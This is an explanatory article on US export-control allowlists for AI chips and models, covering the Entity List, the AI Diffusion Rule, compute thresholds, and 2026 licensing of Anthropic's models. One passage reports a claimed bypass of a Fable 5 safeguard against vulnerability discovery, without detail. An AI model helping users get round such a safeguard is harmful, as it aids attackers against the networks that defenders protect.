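# US Commerce Department allowlists for AI models and chips

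## How US export controls work and what an allowlist changes

In export control, an allowlist is a list of the countries, companies or people who may receive something the law otherwise restricts. Press reports also call it a "whitelist". The US Commerce Department keeps several such lists for artificial intelligence (AI). They cover the chips that train and run AI models, the data centers that house those chips, the companies that design and package the chips and, since June 2026, some AI models. Almost all of these lists work as exemptions from a license requirement.

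### The agency and its powers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods, software and technical knowledge that also have military uses, while the State Department handles arms. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and decides on license applications.

Other departments have a say. The Defense Department plays a key role in evaluating applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The November 2026 rule on renting AI chips from abroad carries the bureau's name, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, as BIS itself stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is what US official documents of late 2026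 call AI.)

The bureau's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiration date. The act directs the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. The Secretary can also require licenses, attach conditions to them, revoke them, and create exceptions "as warranted". One clause provides for individual notices telling a person that an export needs a license.

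Commerce bases its allowlists on its powers to require licenses and make exceptions, although none of these clauses mentions a list of approved recipients. An allowlist therefore matters only for transactions that the underlying license requirement covers.

Congress also set limits in the U.S. Code's statement of policy, which allows export controls only after full consideration of their economic impact and "only to the extent necessary" for security or foreign policy. Congress called for a transparent and predictable system, and acknowledged that controls the United States applies alone are generally less effective when foreign suppliers sell the same items.

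The procedure is fast, however, because ECRA lets BIS issue binding rules without first proposing them and taking comments, as most federal agencies must. BIS did this in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The November 2026 rule on remote access took effect on the day of publication, with sixty days for comments afterwards.

### Finding out whether a shipment needs a license

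An exporter first has to determine whether the EAR apply. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, they cover everything located in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled US content, and some that are made with US technology. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need US permission to be shipped to Thailand. Published information and software mostly fall outside the rules. An item covered by the EAR does not necessarily need a license.

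That depends on four main facts, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* arranges as steps. For example, an American distributor might want to sell a server full of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, to a data center company in Malaysia.

The distributor first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which gives every controlled item a code. The H100 falls under 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list get the catch-all code EAR99. Exporters classify their own goods and are responsible for mistakes, though they can ask BIS for a ruling.

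The exporter then checks the destination. For most entries, this means consulting the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control, where an "X" means that the shipment needs a license. A few entries, including those for AI chips, name their destinations in the text instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Malaysia to the named destinations on 19 November 2026. The distributor now needs a license unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, and even then the sale must be reported.

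An export can need a license because of who receives it, even if the destination alone would not require one. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS requires a license to export AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company operates. This rule would cover a German data center with a parent in Beijing.

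The fourth fact is the end use. Even a buyer with a clean record needs a license if the distributor knows the chips will serve a restricted purpose, such as supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The BIS guide also lists a fifth fact, other conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.

The checks on recipient and end use also apply to EAR99 goods. An exporter can ship an office printer to Malaysia without a license, but not to a Malaysian firm that BIS has barred from receiving US exports.

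### Licenses, exceptions and named parties

A license is the government's permission for particular exports, and BIS announces in advance how it will treat different kinds of applications. Applicants should expect to be refused under a "presumption of denial", while under "case-by-case review" BIS decides based on the facts of each application. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It also set conditions. For example, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States.

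A license exception is a standing permission to export without applying for a license. Anyone who meets its terms can use it, and the exporter decides whether those terms are met. License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, for example, is for companies that handle controlled chips while making them. Exceptions generally do not override restrictions on the recipient or the end use. Validated end user (VEU) status is a similar permission granted to a specific company. BIS vets the company once, and suppliers may then ship listed items to it without a license for each shipment.

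Country groups are lettered lists that let one rule refer to many countries at once. Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and appears throughout the AI chip rules. Other rules use Group A:5 to ease restrictions. A foreign company that lawfully holds controlled US technology needs no further license to share it with a regular employee who is a citizen only of an A:5 country, if the sharing happens in an A:5 country or the United States.

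The Entity List is the best-known blocklist, a list of parties who may not receive something that is otherwise free to trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *License requirements that apply to entities ...* requires officials to have "specific and articulable facts" that a foreign company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so, before they add it. The rule also allows BIS to list high-risk addresses, but never a US person. Each entry states which items need a license and how BIS will review applications. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a license to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced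 Chips*.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a chip company in Texas shows controlled design technology to an engineer who is in the United States on a work visa, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* covers technology and source code but not object code, which is the form of a program that a machine runs. According to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports*, citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, do not count as foreign for this purpose.

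The is-informed letter is BIS's quickest tool. It notifies one company that specified exports now need a license. BIS does not have to publish a rule first, and the requirement does not apply to the company's competitors. On 12 June 2026, BIS sent such a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models. Lawyers dispute whether the EAR authorize such a requirement.

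### Two opposite defaults

A buyer that nobody has examined can purchase under a blocklist, but under an allowlist it must first get a license.

If a company registers next month in a country that no chip rule singles out, the Entity List does not name it and so does not restrict its purchases. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the same company would have needed a license or an exception to buy advanced chips. The rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a license to send advanced chips, or the core files of the most advanced models, to any user in any country, with exceptions for destinations and users that BIS considered safe.

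A blocklist does not stop sales to front companies that officials have not yet identified. BIS tried to narrow this gap in September 2025 by also restricting affiliates of certain listed firms, but it suspended the change that November and has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. An allowlist blocks unidentified front companies, but it also blocks every harmless buyer that has not yet been vetted, and buyers have to show that they should be approved.

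BIS often puts an allowlist inside a blocklist, or the reverse. The November 2026 rule named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with a high risk of diversion, meaning that approved recipients there might pass chips on to forbidden ones. This list of countries is a blocklist, since unlisted countries face no new requirement. Within the five countries, the rule works as an allowlist, because every buyer of advanced chips needs a license except companies with a US headquarters or parent.

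### Measuring a chip

Some of the rules count computing power rather than chips. The EAR's unit is total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many operations a chip performs each second with the bit length of those operations, that is, how many binary digits each number has:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 989 is the "dense" rate. Chip makers also advertise a higher "sparse" rate, reached by skipping zeros in the data, which the EAR measure excludes. The formula multiplies by bit length because chips run faster on shorter numbers. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is nearly the same at both lengths.

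Regulators can also set thresholds for the combined TPP of many chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies when a data center provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so it takes 759 of them to exceed that threshold.

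### Holding a model and using one

Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but export controls are harder to apply to AI models. A model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust bit by bit during training. According to the Diffusion Rule, the weights are the part worth guarding because the rest of the program is often public, or much easier to reconstruct than new weights are to train.

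Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model on their own hardware, modify it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Someone who uses the model over a network only sends requests to the developer's servers and receives answers, so the developer can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or close the account. After the June letter, Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown.

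Still, the remote user benefits from the model for as long as the connection lasts. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the difference as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

US export rules developed to control who possesses a technology. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. It took a similar view of foreign users' access to software on US servers, provided they could not download the software or obtain its code. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this history. Even the broad Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of certain closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private), not the use of a model through a network.

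Two measures in 2026 moved away from that position in different ways. The June letter treated access to a model as something Commerce can license directly. The November rule addresses chip rental by requiring a license for the chips themselves if they are bound for, or already inside, a data center that rents out enough computing power to the wrong customers. "Remote access" can mean either using a model or renting chips, and the legal arguments about the two differ.

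### The lists at a glance

Three arrangements in the table below need explaining. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) made foundries and chip packagers presume that certain advanced chips are controlled, and it gave approved designers and packaging companies easier treatment. On 26 June 2026, a second letter to Anthropic lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations named in "Annex A". Trusted partners are organizations that the US government has accepted for access to an advanced model that others cannot yet use.

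| List | What it names | Who keeps it | Published? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List (a blocklist) | Foreign parties and addresses that need a license | BIS | Yes | Yes, without the suspended extension to affiliates |
| Country rules for AI chips | Destinations that need a license, and the exempt US-headquartered buyers there | BIS | Yes | Yes, in their present form since 19 November 2026 |
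| Diffusion Rule exceptions | Destinations and users exempt from a worldwide license requirement | BIS | Yes | No. BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it on 19 November 2026 |
| Data center VEUs | Data centers that BIS has vetted in advance | BIS | The program's rules are | Apparently yes: the program dates from 2024, before the Diffusion Rule |
| Approved chip designers and packagers | Companies that get easier treatment under the foundry rules | BIS | Yes | Yes, with fewer options for unapproved designers since November 2026 |
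| Annex A | Organizations that may receive Claude Mythos 5 without a license | Commerce Department | Not as a public rule | Took effect on 26 June 2026; the section on the June orders takes up what followed |
| Trusted partners | Organizations with early access to new models | AI developers and the US government | No published rule | In use, as an arrangement rather than a regulation |

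## The security reasons for naming who may have access

US officials have given four reasons for deciding in advance who may have AI chips and models. Foreign militaries and intelligence services would gain from the technology. Blocklists cannot keep it from them, because new front companies appear faster than officials can list them. The people who protect hospitals, banks and power grids should get models that are good at hacking before attackers get them. And since foreign buyers want American technology, the government can ask for security commitments in return. The Biden and Trump administrations have emphasized different reasons.

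### What adversaries would gain

In the November 2026 rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that an adversary with enough computing power could develop weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 listed similar threats but also included mass surveillance, and it focused more on people outside governments. In that rule, the bureau cited an intelligence assessment that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The bureau gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives an amateur instructions and helps when something goes wrong.

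Most buyers of AI chips are civilian, so the security case for restricting them depends on a link between civilian companies and the military. For China, officials point to "military-civil fusion", which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes as policies by which the Chinese government has sought to turn commercial advances in chips and AI to military use. If that link is strong, it makes sense to restrict a company because its parent is in China, whatever the company makes.

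BIS treats some uses as less dangerous than others, though. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. In January 2026 BIS had also made it easier to sell certain chips to China itself, if the buyer screens out unauthorized remote users. Either officials think the danger varies a good deal with the chip and the use, or they accept some danger for the sake of trade.

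Restricting access also helps only if the adversary could not get the same capability elsewhere. Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about this in June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the Mythos and Fable models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the government believed users could bypass a Fable 5 safeguard meant to stop them from using the model to find software vulnerabilities. The company replied that the bypass had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. If so, keeping Fable 5 from an adversary because of that bypass would achieve little.

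### Front companies

BIS described the weakness of blocklists in its *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule. Until then, an Entity List listing covered a company and its local branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed firm could set up a new company abroad and buy through it. BIS would then have to find the new company and publish another rule to add it to the list, after which the firm could set up another.

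In 2025, BIS expanded its blocklist instead of creating an allowlist. It automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, a test the Treasury Department already used for sanctions. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, presented the change as closing loopholes. Exporters would have had to find out who owned each customer, and they would have been liable even for honest mistakes. An ownership test also misses a front company whose registered owners have no connection to a listed firm.

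BIS has since suspended the Affiliates Rule, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the latest extension of that suspension to the truce. The government has therefore chosen to leave open part of the gap that allowlists are supposed to fill.

Even if blocklists fail, an allowlist helps only if officials can recognize a front company when it applies. A firm that has fooled an exporter with a borrowed name and a plausible website may fool BIS as well. But officials have some advantages over the exporter because they can demand documents, consult intelligence agencies and make the applicant wait.

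The November rule leaves reviewers with less to check, because it exempts any buyer in its five high-risk countries that has a US headquarters or parent. The exemption works if US parent companies closely monitor how their foreign subsidiaries use the chips.

### Defenders before attackers

A model that can find a flaw in hospital software is useful both to the company that has to fix the flaw and to the criminal who wants to exploit it. The law firm WilmerHale writes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the same capability helps or harms depending on who holds it. This is the reason for giving defenders access before attackers.

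In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told officials to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", among others, get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Developers and the government would choose trusted partners for early access under a voluntary framework. The order also called for a clearinghouse, run with industry, to check reported vulnerabilities and coordinate patches.

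A head start is useful only if attackers lack a comparable model in the meantime and defenders use the time well. A rural hospital may have nobody who could run such a model or act on what it finds. The clearinghouse partly solves this, because a hospital can install a patch without using the model that found the flaw. Each recipient added to the list protects another network but creates another place from which access could leak.

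Restricting a model can also take it away from defenders. After Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable in response to the letter of 12 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, as Reuters reported. Two weeks later Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026).

### Access in exchange for commitments

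The Biden administration made this argument most openly. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), officials promised companies and countries access to models and large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), to get advance approval a data center had to show who owned it, vet its staff and supply chain, and meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security standard for cloud services.

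Most countries faced a cap on chip imports, but a government could get a higher cap by reaching an understanding with the US government, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains.

Officials also cared where data centers were built. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. The rule required American companies with worldwide approval to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States. Another Biden official, Tarun Chhabra, told reporters that building at home would keep powerful systems away from adversaries and prevent the United States from depending on other countries for AI, according to PBS.

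The United States can ask for these commitments only while buyers have no good alternative. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, warned that countries outside the favored group might gradually move out of US control by building enough of their own AI industry to gain some independence. They might also turn to open models, whose published weights the Diffusion Rule did not control.

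### An illustration of the two kinds of error

Suppose that 1,000 companies want to buy advanced chips (all numbers here are invented). Of these, 980 are honest and 20 are diverters, which would pass the chips on to a forbidden user. Officials have already identified 5 of the diverters.

| Default | Diverters who can buy | Honest companies that can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of the 5 known diverters | 15 | 980 |
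| Allowlist before any vetting | 0 | 0 |
| Allowlist after one year of slow, good vetting | 1 | 186 |
| Allowlist after good vetting of everyone | 5 | 931 |
| Allowlist after poor vetting of everyone | 10 | 931 |

"Good" vetting here means that reviewers catch 10 of the 15 unknown diverters, and "poor" vetting means that they catch 5. In both cases, they wrongly refuse 5 percent of honest applicants, or 49 companies.

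After good reviewers have assessed everyone, the allowlist has stopped 10 more diverters than the blocklist and turned away 49 honest companies, or about 5 for every extra diverter stopped. With poor reviewers, the ratio doubles to about 10.

Delay keeps chips from far more honest companies than mistakes do. Suppose the good reviewers get through only a fifth of the unknown applicants in the first year. They catch 2 of the 3 diverters they see and approve 186 of the 196 honest companies. That leaves 794 honest companies without chips, nearly all because they are still waiting, or about 57 for every extra diverter stopped. Counting only diverters would make the year look like a success, since just one got through.

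The blocklist can improve as well. If officials identified 10 more diverters during the year, only 5 could still buy, and no honest company would lose anything. The government replies that those 10 would soon return under new names and may already have received some chips. An allowlist therefore makes most sense where diverters can set up new companies quickly and reviewers can check applicants quickly.

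Counting companies leaves out how much each one buys. A company that diverts chips does more damage if it has a large data center than if it has a single server. It may do even more if it gets onto the allowlist, because approved companies can skip the checks on each later shipment.

### Legitimate users nobody has heard of

The main objection in principle to allowlists is that they put the burden of proof on companies that have done nothing wrong, such as the honest ones still waiting at the end of that first year. A large cloud provider can draw on lawyers, audits and a long record, while a start-up or a small university laboratory may have none of these, even if it is just as trustworthy.

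The Biden administration responded with exceptions for harmless trade. The Diffusion Rule let companies export small amounts of computing power without a license to almost any country not under an arms embargo. When a buyer needed a license, BIS would presume approval until the buyer's country reached its cap. Companies from most of the world could also apply for approved data center status, so an unknown company was not supposed to be shut out permanently.

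This is a reasonable answer for chips, because the danger grows with the quantity, and a laboratory with a handful of them cannot train a frontier model. It is weaker for models that are good at hacking, since a single account might be enough to find a serious vulnerability, and no amount of access may be safe to give a stranger.

For AI models, the Trump administration included small institutions among the intended beneficiaries of its June order. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House also denied being "in the business of picking winners and losers". Yet when Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 later that month, it kept controls in place for every organization it had not named, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick later withdrew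 all the controls after BIS reassessed the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### What each administration wanted

The Biden administration wanted to shape where the world's AI industry would grow. Concerned about what BIS called "unchecked proliferation", it required a license nearly everywhere so that it had something to offer in exchange for security commitments. Its January 2025 announcement treated offensive hacking as one danger among several and did not propose to give defenders a head start.

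The Trump administration abandoned that plan in May 2025. BIS objected that the rule burdened industry and offended partners by making them "second-tier", according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. Two months later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argued for selling widely because the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. On this view, turning away an honest foreign buyer harms national security as well as the seller.

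By June 2026 hacking had become the main concern. WilmerHale called the executive order a notable shift for an administration that had mostly left AI developers alone. The order relied on cooperation, and its section on frontier models stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later Lutnick, citing a different law, required a license for Anthropic's two models. He justified the requirement by what foreign militaries might do with the models, whereas the order had focused on helping defenders.

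The November rule returned to chips and focused mainly on adversaries' gains and on evasion. It covers far fewer buyers than the Diffusion Rule would have, which fits the administration's wish for American technology to be adopted worldwide. It also relies less on bargaining, since a buyer cannot earn the exemption in the five named countries by promising better security. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system.

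## Country lists: where AI chips may go without a license

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the fullest country allowlist the Commerce Department has written, although companies never had to comply with it. It named the countries that could receive AI chips freely and limited exports to nearly all others. In November 2026, BIS replaced it with a much narrower requirement that adds five risky countries to some older country groups and does not affect most of the world.

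### A license for every destination

Before 2025, BIS controlled AI chips mainly by destination. It first required licenses for China in October 2022. A year later it added other countries in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5. BIS believed that even a few chips could help the armed forces and intelligence services of such countries.

In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed a different risk, posed by large numbers of chips in places where exports had never required a license. Anyone who controlled enough of these chips could train an advanced model. BIS cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in such places.

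BIS therefore required a license for every destination in the world. The requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower chips with a lot of computing power for their size. The H100's TPP is 15,824, more than three times the threshold. BIS then wrote exceptions that depended on where the buyer and its parent company were and how much the buyer wanted.

### Partners, embargoed countries and the middle

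Eighteen foreign partners were exempt from the license requirement. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway and ten of the European Union's 27 members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland). Poland and Portugal were among the EU members left out. The other six partners were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS gave two criteria. The government had to have measures against diversion, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further security interests they shared with the United States.

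The buyer, its headquarters and its ultimate parent all had to be in listed countries, which excluded the German branch of a company from an unlisted country. The buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips on to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold for model weights. If its purchases reached 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send that certificate to BIS.

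BIS kept its strict rules for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. It would presumptively deny a license to any buyer there, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there, wherever the chips were going.

Every other country fell into a middle group. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its cap, and then refuse them. Each country got the same cap, 790 million TPP in total for 2025 through 2027, so Luxembourg could have as many chips as Brazil. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could get up to double that cap.

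BIS meant to count the chips in a country and to stop counting those that broke, got lost or left. Applicants had to attach a purchase order for the actual quantity, and licenses would generally last one year. Both conditions would have made it harder to reserve part of a country's cap for a sale that might never happen. Approved data centers had separate allowances, and BIS said that chips sent to them would not count toward the host country's cap. The cap therefore limited only buyers without that approval, and a country could end up with far more chips than its cap.

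### The limits in H100s

Dividing a TPP limit by the TPP of one H100 shows how many chips it allows:

Country cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Small-order limit: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,699.9, or 1,699 whole H100s

The small-order limit applied to each buyer in each calendar year. A company could buy chips below the limit without a license unless it was in Macau or an embargoed country, or had its headquarters or parent company there. It had to certify that its total purchases from all sellers stayed under the limit, and it could not use the exception to buy through a distributor. The limit is 800 TPP less than the total for 1,700 H100s, so BIS probably based it on that round number.

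The amount of training a buyer could do with these quantities can be compared with the rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights, which was 10^26 training operations. A reasonable assumption for a large training run is that H100s reach 40 percent of their top speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

| Chips | Basis | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,699 H100s | One buyer's small-order limit for one year | About 4.7 years |
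| 49,900 H100s | One country's cap through 2027 | About 59 days |

A small buyer could not realistically have trained such a model, but a country that put its whole allowance into one data center could have done so in two months. BIS accepted this because it wanted the middle group to be able to develop models short of the frontier, and because it expected the largest training clusters to grow many times over by the end of the decade.

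Orders under the small-order exception would not have counted toward a country's cap, because BIS planned to add up only the chips it had licensed, and small orders needed no license. Thirty companies that each bought the maximum would have received 50,970 H100s in a single year, more than the country's cap for all three years. The exception allowed this only if the thirty companies were really separate, so BIS faced the front-company problem here too, on a smaller scale. It would still have had a record of the companies, because sellers had to file each buyer's certificate within 30 days and report every shipment above 3,200,000 TPP, or 202 H100s.

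### Closed weights and open weights

The Diffusion Rule also required a license to export the weights of any closed AI model trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS used training computation as a proxy for ability because a model of a given design generally gets better with more of it. It did not control weaker models because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar ones.

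BIS used the same list of partners for model weights but was stricter with the middle group. For that group, it presumed denial from the start and offered neither a cap nor an exception for small orders. This makes sense, because exporting one H100 too many is a minor problem, while a developer cannot take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. Anyone with the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards built into the developer's chatbot.

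Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could store weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries, if they met certain security requirements. An American cloud company could have kept a frontier model on its servers in Brazil, while a Brazilian company would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS exempted these companies' foreign employees from the deemed export requirement for weights, but its June 2026 letter to Anthropic had no such exemption.

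BIS also claimed authority over models trained abroad on chips made with US technology. Otherwise, a developer could have avoided the control by training its model in another country.

BIS left out open-weight models partly because US export rules generally do not cover published material. It also thought that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. In its view, published weights let small research groups study how to make models safer, small companies build products such as translation apps, and governments examine the risks for themselves.

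BIS also required no license for a closed model less powerful than the best open model, because there would be no reason to steal a model worse than one anyone could download. The control would therefore have loosened each time anyone, including a developer in China, published a stronger open model.

The threshold had another weakness that follows from BIS's own reasoning. BIS attributed the lead of closed models partly to their developers' secret methods for getting more ability out of the same amount of computation. As those methods improve, increasingly capable models will fall below any fixed number of operations. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

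### Eighteen months without a replacement

In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. It promised a new system but had not fully worked out what that would be, according to Morrison Foerster. The replacement took eighteen months, during which the old text stayed in the regulations.

Companies could not easily tell which requirements remained in force after the announcement, because parts of the Diffusion Rule repeated or reinforced earlier guidance. The main confusion was about foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS had required a license to supply them with advanced chips since November 2023, and on 31 May 2026 it confirmed that this requirement still applied (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

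NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the same episode as a door the administration had left open for a year, and says it is unclear how many chips went through. According to BIS, the requirement had never lapsed, so any such sale without a license would have broken the rules. But the guidance did not call for data centers to stop using the chips they had received, or for suppliers to stop servicing them. Whichever legal reading is correct, the requirement would do little to stop sellers who believed it was suspended.

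BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement, the list of partners, the country caps and the control on model weights, which no longer have an entry on the Commerce Control List. It also removed the small-order exception, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the repeal.

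BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One is the exception for companies that handle controlled chips while manufacturing them. The other extends US authority over foreign-made advanced chips to shipments anywhere in the world. Before 2025, that authority covered only chips going to certain groups of countries. BIS can now require a license for a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Brazil.

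### The present list

BIS has restored the older license requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It reviews applications for those five countries case by case, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Under the exemption for buyers with a US headquarters or parent, the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must file reports. Gayed says these are due monthly, starting in December 2026.

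The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The table compares how the two systems treat several buyers. It leaves out the Entity List, approved data centers and the new restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies.

| Buyer | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
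|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany, 10,000 H100s | No license, with a certificate | No license |
| Polish company in Poland, 10,000 H100s | License, with approval presumed up to the cap | No license |
| US company in Malaysia, 10,000 H100s | License, with approval presumed | No license, but the seller reports |
| German company in Malaysia, 10,000 H100s | License, with approval presumed | License, case by case |
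| Malaysian company in Malaysia, 10,000 H100s | License, with approval presumed up to the cap | License, case by case |
| Malaysian university in Malaysia, 8 H100s | No license, with a certificate | License, case by case |
| Chinese-owned company in Germany, 10,000 H100s | License, with denial presumed | License |

The Polish company and buyers in most of the old middle group are much better off under the current system. The Malaysian university is worse off because the new requirement has no equivalent of the exception for small orders.

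The German company in Malaysia is also worse off, even though Germany is a close US ally. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have treated it much like an American company in the same place. Now only American-owned companies qualify for the exemption. There is a security argument for this, since US authorities can more easily investigate and punish a parent company based in the United States. But they have some power over a German parent too, and Gayed points out that the exemption favors American companies over foreign competitors in five fast-growing cloud markets.

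### Naming risks instead of allies

The two systems differ most in how they treat a country that officials have not thought much about. The Diffusion Rule would have imposed a license requirement and a cap on such a country, while the current system imposes neither.

Officials are more likely to notice when they wrongly leave a country off a list of allies than off a list of risks. Honest buyers in a safe country that isn't listed as an ally lose chips and complain. But nobody complains when a dangerous country is missing from the risk list, because the diverters are getting what they want, so officials may find out only after the chips have gone.

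Diverters can also evade a list of risky countries by moving to one that is not on it. The Entity List has the same weakness with companies, but a country list should be somewhat harder to evade because there are only about 200 countries to watch, while anyone can register another company. Moving is also expensive for a large data center, which needs land, buildings and a power supply, whereas a smuggler with a few crates of servers only needs a different shipping route. The five-country requirement will therefore probably hinder big data centers more than small smugglers, unless the Secretary adds countries quickly.

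The two rules also give governments different incentives. A country in the Diffusion Rule's middle group could earn a bigger cap by promising to protect chips. Under the November rule, an unlisted country already has free access and can lose it by tolerating diversion. Washington therefore has less to offer such a country but can still threaten to list it. That threat is credible only if governments can tell what would get them listed, so the reasons for choosing the first five countries matter.

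### Why these five

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has said little about that. In the rule, it describes the five as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and elsewhere calls the risk "unacceptable". When it announced the rule, it spoke of data centers in "third countries" without naming any.

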